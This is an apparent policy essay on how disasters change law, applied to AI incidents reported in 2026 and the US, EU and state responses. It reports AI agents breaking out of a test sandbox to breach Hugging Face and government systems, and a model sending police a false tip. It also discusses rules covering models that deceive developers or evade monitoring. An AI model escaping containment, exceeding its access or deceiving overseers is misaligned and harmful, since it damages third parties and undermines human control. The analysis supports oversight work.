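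In September 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting substances. They later tightened those limits. By the time of the signing, the UN Environment Programme had spent years preparing the negotiations. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come to support international limits because it expected to sell the substitutes. The Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, also pushed for a strong treaty. Every country has since ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of these substances compared with 1990.

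The ozone hole was a less clear warning than people often describe. When countries signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs had caused the hole, and no one could identify a person it had injured.

COVID-19 did far more visible harm, and it came after several warnings. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, countries revised the international rules on reporting disease. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, experts called for much better preparation, but no new treaty followed. In December 2021, nearly two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of the World Health Organization agreed to negotiate one. They adopted it in May 2025, without the US. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the members left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines to later negotiations.

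Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines remarkably fast, but rich countries bought most of the early supply, and governments have done little that might prevent the next pandemic. Governments had an institution and plenty of proposals, but they also had a long economic crisis to deal with, and the US and China were arguing about where the virus came from.

### The conditions that might matter

These cases suggest that five conditions help a shock change law: a clear cause, sudden and visible harm, stakes that several countries share, an institution that can act, and a ready proposal. The table also includes the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which was a deliberate attack but led governments to discuss far more radical controls than any of the accidents did.

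| Shock | Clear cause | Sudden, visible harm | Shared stakes | Existing institution | Ready proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but new | Yes, by 1946 | No agreement on international control |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes | Yes, mostly abroad | Not needed for a US law | Yes | Yes | Binding US law |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Sudden, with little harm | Few | Yes | Partly | New US rules and an industry inspectorate; no treaty |
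| Ozone hole, 1985 | Not yet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Later | Voluntary international plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Disputed | Visible, but drawn out | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weak treaty in 2025 |

The Hiroshima row is the most awkward for using the conditions as a recipe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, which the US presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

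Hiroshima and Chernobyl look almost the same in the table but had opposite results. An important difference is how much each proposal required of the countries that had to agree. The Chernobyl conventions required governments to tell their neighbours about an accident and to help if they could. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up building atomic weapons when the United States already knew how to make them. By this reasoning, an AI incident could fairly easily lead to a treaty on reporting incidents, but an agreement to halt frontier AI development would be much harder to reach because, like the Baruch Plan, it would require countries to give up far more.

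Kingdon would say that the politics were unfavourable in 1946. That is true, but not very useful if we can recognise favourable politics only after a law has passed. Cairney and Zahariadis have therefore proposed signs that analysts could check beforehand. According to Signé, these include whether the governing party "owns" the issue, whether the proposal fits the national mood, and whether organised opposition is limited. Nobody has established how well these signs would have predicted the cases in the table.

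### The eight criteria and an AI-assisted pandemic

The eight criteria of the 2026 LessWrong framework for AI warning shots overlap only partly with these five conditions. Both lists include a ready response and an event that makes a sudden impression. The framework has no criterion for institutions or for stakes that countries share, but its criteria include whether the event is likely to happen and whether it would come in time.

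Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses an AI model to help him make a more contagious influenza virus, and three million people die over 18 months.

| Criterion | How the pandemic would do |
|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since AI models can already help with some of the work |
| Timely | Doubtful, because governments would be busy with the sick while AI development continued |
| Visceral | Yes |
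| Sudden | Mostly, since deaths would rise over weeks |
| Unexpected | Yes for most people, but not for biosecurity specialists |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful, unless investigators found the man's conversations with the model |
| Backlash | Doubtful, because AI would also help to develop the vaccine |
| Response available | Partly, for example compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The framework's original assessments omit the last criterion because it depends mostly on preparation rather than on the event. On the other seven, the pandemic does best on shock and visible harm, where COVID-19 also did well. It does worst on attribution, which even a lucky investigation might not settle. The man would have used textbooks, equipment and perhaps several AI models, so an AI company could argue that he would have succeeded without its model.

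An event can lead to a policy response without meeting all eight criteria. If all eight were required, and each had an independent 80% chance of being met, an event would qualify only about 17% of the time. The ozone hole was neither visceral nor sudden in its effects, yet it led to one of the most successful environmental treaties ever. A missing criterion makes a response harder, but a good proposal with strong backing can sometimes make up for it. For example, governments could act on the warning about biological weapons by requiring DNA screening, even without a backlash against AI.

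Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that most of the work of changing the law has to happen before an incident. One of them imagines a hospital AI that decides to let intensive care patients die. In this scenario, one hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Earthquake experts had an advantage because the cause was obvious when an earthquake knocked down a school.

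### Warnings that speed up the danger

People can respond to a warning in a way that makes the danger worse. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Germany never came close to building a bomb. The letter was reasonable given what Szilard knew, but it helped to start the American programme that built the first ones.

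In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The US government then greatly increased spending on biodefence, and many more laboratories began to work with dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that the attacker was a scientist at one of the army's own biodefence laboratories, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the growing number of laboratories had increased the overall risk.

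AI companies already make the defensive argument. When Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude for a cyber operation in 2025, it said that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. That is probably true, and a country whose enemies have such tools may have little choice but to use them too. But whether more AI reduces the danger depends on how quickly the same abilities spread. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year on a country's infrastructure, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. That averages 0.2 disasters a year. If better AI halves the chance of success but cheap copies triple the number of attempts, the average rises to 0.3.

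Military uses are even less likely to produce restraint. Ukraine's General Staff says that robots have reduced casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. The sight of an armed robot advancing on a trench might horrify someone, but a parent with a son in the army might reasonably want the army to buy more of them, and a general in a rival country will almost certainly want some too. Tan's model of an AI race has the same problem, since a player that becomes more afraid of a disaster may also become more determined to win.

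### What the famous cases leave out

Seven cases cannot properly test five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and most never appear in the table. Several entries are also debatable, and since everyone already knows the results, someone could easily adjust the entries to make the pattern look neater. Hatz reports Toby Ord's more basic objection that history has no direct counterfactuals. We can't rerun 1962 without Kefauver's bill to see whether Congress would have passed something similar anyway.

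A ready proposal may also matter less than it seems to. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills and resolutions in a typical two-year term, so when a disaster happens, some relevant bill has almost always been introduced already. The successful cases had ready proposals, but the Baruch Plan was also ready, and it failed. If, say, 95% of shocks that changed the law had a proposal waiting, and so did 80% of those that changed nothing, a waiting proposal would be weak evidence that the law will change, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

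The biggest gap in this evidence is the near misses that few people remember. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was not damaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same thing could happen elsewhere, but his warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators made the same mistake 18 months later.

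Chernobyl had a similar precursor. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods into a reactor of the same design could briefly increase its power. The designers told other plants about the flaw but had not corrected it by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion.

As with the foam on the space shuttle, we know about both events because investigators looked for them after a disaster. If 50 near misses were forgotten for every one that changed the law, only about 2% of near misses would have changed it, even if the famous examples suggest a higher rate.

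People sometimes act on a warning without changing any law. In 1978 engineers discovered that a strong storm could bring down the Citicorp skyscraper in New York, and welders secretly strengthened it at night. The public did not find out until 1995, and the discovery changed no laws. Counting only new laws would therefore underestimate how often people learn from near misses.

Birkland's research is better evidence than a list of famous accidents because he compared whole classes of disaster, including many that changed little. But he mostly studied the US, and mostly events that had caused visible damage. A good test would start from a list compiled without regard to fame or outcome, such as the NRC's records of precursors. A researcher could then check how many of those events led to new rules and whether the five conditions predicted which ones.

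### Hasty and misdirected laws

Even when a shock changes the law, the new law may be bad. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, England. Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act about ten weeks later. The Act banned particular breeds, although dogs of any breed can bite, and hospital admissions for dog bites have risen considerably since.

A law can also reduce the danger people have just seen while increasing another. After Fukushima, Germany replaced much of its nuclear power with electricity from fossil fuels. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably better. Others replied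 that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

These problems don't justify ignoring accidents, since the alternative is often no law at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to make effective AI rules may not last, and a legislature that waits for perfect evidence could miss it. Having a proposal ready before an accident reduces the risk of a hasty law, because its drafters have had time to find the mistakes.

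But people with a ready proposal have a strong incentive to present it as the answer to whatever has just happened. The political scientists Cohen, March and Olsen, on whose work Kingdon built, described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues". If a bill requiring an emergency off switch for AI models were already drafted when a breach like the one at Hugging Face occurred, it might well pass, even though the switch would not have helped OpenAI much. OpenAI took far longer to notice what its agents were doing than to stop them.

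## How governments responded to the incidents of 2026

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By early December, politicians had held hearings and introduced several bills, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, but Congress had passed no law in response. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. By comparison, Congress passed a drug law in 1962 less than three months after the thalidomide story reached the front page.

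### Hearings and bills

On 30 September a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

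Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. METR's August report had given the number as tens of thousands. If Painter's figure is right, about 7% of the agents took part in the attack, compared with about 3.5% if there were 20,000.

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, asked why companies shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing negligence and product liability laws might apply, but only after a lot of confusing litigation. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.

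Lawmakers have proposed very different remedies. One, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST write standards for finding, identifying and controlling AI agents on an organisation's network. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares this to putting a licence plate on every agent. An identifier could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that agents had broken in but not whose they were. But it would help only if developers also attached it to agents in tests and the agents could not remove it.

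The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, concerns oversight of frontier AI developers. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require more incident reporting. Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its Republican co-author.

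Senator Bernie Sanders, with Representative Greg Casar, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The ban goes much further than the other proposals and, like the Baruch Plan of 1946, would require the most from those who must agree to it.

More than two dozen members of the House have also prepared for the next incident by joining a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has chairs from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus will help find the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

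### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. News reports linked the bill to the breach, but it is not clear that the bill would have applied to it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. A company would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The department could then order a proportionate response, including a shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

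Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two possible gaps in the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it covers systems that a company offers to others, whereas most of the July agents ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

The gap for unreleased models is probably smaller than it sounds. The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI almost certainly met this test through the models it sold in 2025. A covered company's duties apply to "a covered technology", which the bill defines only by the cost of computing. On a plain reading, an unreleased OpenAI model would therefore be covered if its computing cost was high enough. A company that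 had trained a powerful model but sold nothing would not be covered.

The exclusion for testing is a more serious problem. An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were not part of such an environment, so a court could decide that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left their sandboxes.

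But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the word "other" suggests that the phrase covers tests besides red-teaming. ExploitGym was a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scorer, and the agents were still trying to pass it when they broke in. OpenAI would have a good argument that the bill excludes the breach. The department could not close this gap by itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not of covered incidents.

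Even outside a test, an incident has to fit one of four categories:

- interference with an order to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that nobody intended

The known damage from the breach was too small for the second category. The fourth category fits best, but its definition also contains the exclusion for testing.

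Deleting that exclusion would not have helped Hugging Face much. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its package server, so a report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The bill would also exempt nonpublic information in these reports from disclosure laws, so other companies might never have seen the warning.

Hugging Face's chief executive has not endorsed the bill. According to the New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, he wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting letting the government throttle models.

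The bill was still in committee on 26 November. House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post a week earlier, and he hoped to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January.

### The accord and the task force

The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

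Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a promise to ensure that models do not hack or gain unintended access to technical systems. It adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

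A good outside auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared a server. But the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The companies can largely choose their own auditors and oversight boards, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026).

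Trump also signed two executive orders that day, which do bind federal agencies. One introduced "super intelligence" as an official term, and the other revamped a government website, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies then agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the accord nonbinding.

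On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which had 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. At its first meeting it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which David Sacks leads, will separately study the risks.

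The task force soon took a firmer tone than the accord. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications and sent police a false tip, the task force demanded that AI companies report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, dates the demand to 10 October and treats it as the start of mandatory accountability.

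The task force said that notification was not optional but specified no penalties, according to the Polish station RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory.

The voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October fits the July breach more closely than any of the bills does. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their test environments, National Law Review reports. They should use disposable infrastructure where they can, and send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only approved destinations. The guidance also recommends planting canaries, decoys that raise an alarm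 if an agent reaches somewhere it should not, according to The Vanguard USA. A company that followed this advice would have had to restrict the package server's route to the internet.

### Courts, regulators and other governments

On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. An injunction would bind OpenAI in a way the accord does not, but it would not apply to other developers.

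The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters confirmed the inquiry on 30 September.

US states had already passed laws on frontier AI, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. But these laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The EU was better prepared on paper, because its AI Act already required providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed other EU rules, on high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 and August 2028.

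In Britain, the AI Security Institute's own tests produced some of the year's best evidence, but the government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

TechRadar reports that the systems AI agents reached included the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

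The US and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. Washington announced the agreement on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two governments also planned a wider dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. Like the conventions adopted after Chernobyl, the channel requires little of either government.

| Measure | Type | Latest reported status |
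|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law | In a House committee on 26 November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed law | Announced by 21 September; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed law | Under revision; no new text by 26 November |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Proposed law | Not enacted |
| White House accord | Voluntary | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
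| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary | Published on 16 October |
| Task force's disclosure demand | Official demand | No penalties specified in October |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | Court case | Filed on 29 September |
| FTC inquiry | Investigation | Confirmed on 30 September |
| US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments | Announced on 25 September |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted before the breach | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
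| EU duty to report serious incidents | Enacted before the breach | In force |

### What the incidents caused

Several of these measures began before anyone outside the companies knew about the breach. The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure and ten days before the US House recorded the bill's introduction. The breach therefore helped publicise the bill but did not inspire its text. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that the sponsors also cited an event of 12 June, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

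The administration had also been moving towards more oversight since the spring because of new models' capabilities. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to review powerful models after Anthropic withheld Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government access to such models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

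The White House's process for reviewing AI models was still not very open after the incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for these reviews. Axios reported that the framework contained no standard for telling the public about incidents.

The FRONTIER Act likewise grew out of a June draft. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry predated OpenAI's admission. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's guidance followed a July 2025 recommendation and a May 2026 workshop.

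The incidents had a clearer effect on the lawsuit, the Senate hearing and the task force's disclosure demand, all of which responded to particular cases. They probably also led to the accord's promise about hacking, and they made the federal guidance more urgent. The June order might still have led to some kind of voluntary agreement without the incidents.

Support for the AI Kill Switch Act grew slowly. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a tracker of the bill, lists Moran as the only cosponsor from July. Two more members signed in mid-September and nine in October, bringing the total to 12, including two Republicans. If the breach alone had persuaded them, more would probably have signed in the summer, although Congress does little in August. By October, members had other possible reasons to sign, since OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also probed government websites, and an election was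 a month away.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in that election. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, it doesn't distinguish voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices from those afraid of rogue agents. Lau and colleagues reasonably see a mandate to address AI policy, but the poll doesn't show which AI problem voters want Congress to address.

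An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. We would need answers to the same question from June to measure the effect of the breach. Many people also worry about their jobs, and AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the incidents as strengthening those existing fears.

AP says that testimony to Congress in early December by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, increased lawmakers' sense of urgency about AI, but they were more concerned about chips reaching China than about AI agents escaping from tests.

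### The case against new rules

The most common objection to strict rules was that China would not follow them. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because rivals with better AI could create dangers the US would be less able to handle. Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing that China would not join an American pause. Lawler argued that a pause would not give anyone a kill switch or let a hospital see which agents were on its network.

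Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He may be right, but Beijing could restrain such agents and still develop AI quickly.

The objection is much stronger against a pause than against a duty to report incidents. Writing a report takes some staff time but need not delay a model. A report could help a rival if it revealed too much about a system, but a regulator can keep technical details secret and still warn the people affected.

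Clayton also argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The lawsuit against OpenAI may test part of this claim. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a court usually acts after somebody has been harmed and can identify who did it. Hugging Face could not at first identify who was responsible.

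Others dismissed the danger itself. According to 444, Trump said in September that only "extremely negative forces" talked about such risks. Klonick's complaint about hype is more substantial. But anyone who agrees with her should oppose a law built around an emergency switch and support several of the less dramatic proposals.

### Which conditions were present

The incidents fully met only one or two of the five conditions that seem to help a shock change law. Governments shared an interest because agents from American companies had reached systems in other countries. There were many proposals, but Congress had not settled on one, and the bill most associated with the breach might not have covered it.

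The cause was still in dispute. The harm was sudden but small, and the public did not see most of it. Companies also disclosed several incidents months late, so Congress faced a series of past incidents instead of one emergency.

Institutions were only partly ready. NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute had the expertise to study the problem, but neither could order a developer to change how it tests models. Legal power made a difference in the Nvidia affair, where the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports. On 16 November, 18 days after the story broke, it issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put trade restrictions on seven Asian companies. Some of this may have been in preparation before the story broke, but officials did not have to wait for a new law.

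Congress could also attach its bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. The bills on AI agents had no similar route to passage, and Trump opposed serious restrictions on AI development. The new Congress could create such a route in January, but Trump could still veto its bills.

By early December, governments had not clearly heeded the warning. The federal guidance would reduce the risk of another escape if companies followed it, and the accord could do the same if its auditors were independent and competent. The first deadline for hiring those auditors was 31 December.

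## Reporting and investigating near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

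A crash leaves wreckage and victims, so somebody has to investigate. Often the only people who know about a near miss are those who made the mistake, and they could lose their jobs for admitting it. With AI agents, perhaps nobody knows, because the only evidence is in an unread log. TechRadar reports that the false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The article's author, who works for a security vendor, thinks the true number of cases is probably above 80, compared with the roughly 30 disclosed.

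### How pilots report their own mistakes

After the Dulles crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report near misses, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA understands aircraft and cannot punish pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports, and NASA receives about 100,000 a year. Analysts with aviation experience read them and may phone the reporter for details. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They remove names and other identifying details, and send the reporter back the date-stamped part of the form that identified them. Many of the reports then go into a public database.

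FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, a pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The pilot must also have gone the previous five years without the FAA finding them in violation. Even then, the FAA can put the violation on the pilot's record.

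A pilot who enters the wrong airspace by mistake has a good reason to report it, while one who flew drunk gains nothing by reporting it. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to crash investigators, with names included.

Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how often anything happens. It is much better at revealing hazards, such as a confusing chart that has misled several crews.

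### How crash investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the US and major rail, road and marine accidents. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. The board's independence has limits, since President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term had ended.

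Airlines must notify the board immediately of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. They must also preserve the wreckage and records. Investigators can enter the site, test parts, demand documents and subpoena witnesses. They usually invite the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to supply technical experts, but they exclude lawyers and insurers.

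The board then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone or order an airline to do anything, though the Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so the board doesn't have to write its findings with a trial in mind. People can still face lawsuits and prosecution after a crash. Plaintiffs can use the facts the board's investigators collect, and the FBI takes over the investigation if the attorney general concludes that a crime may have caused the crash.

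### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that lawmakers aligned some of its key definitions with California's. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents in both states:

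- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour

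A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause covers events that hurt nobody.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary 2025 code of practice helps companies show that they comply, and adds reporting deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

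In May, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed a category for misuse and malfunction that counted only events that caused harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US federal guidance of October 2026, also covers harmless control incidents and control near-misses.

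| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of deception | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials |
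| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same | Same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other officials |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No | Not stated; doubtful for models never put on the market | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
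| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Serious incident, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes, for models the code covers | Same as the Act |
| US federal guidance | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents | Control incident or near-miss | None that binds; public details as early as feasible | Yes | Yes, its main subject | Those affected, NIST, the NSA and, where appropriate, the public |

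California and New York both exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, but officials do not have to review those reports.

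Large developers must also send New York summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The summaries might reveal a series of breakouts that were individually too small to report. But the developer writes the assessments, so the state will see the pattern only if the developer has noticed it.

A 2022 US law would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours, but it has still not taken full effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. The duty to report would fall on the victim, who may not know whose AI agent was responsible.

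### What the federal guidance recommends

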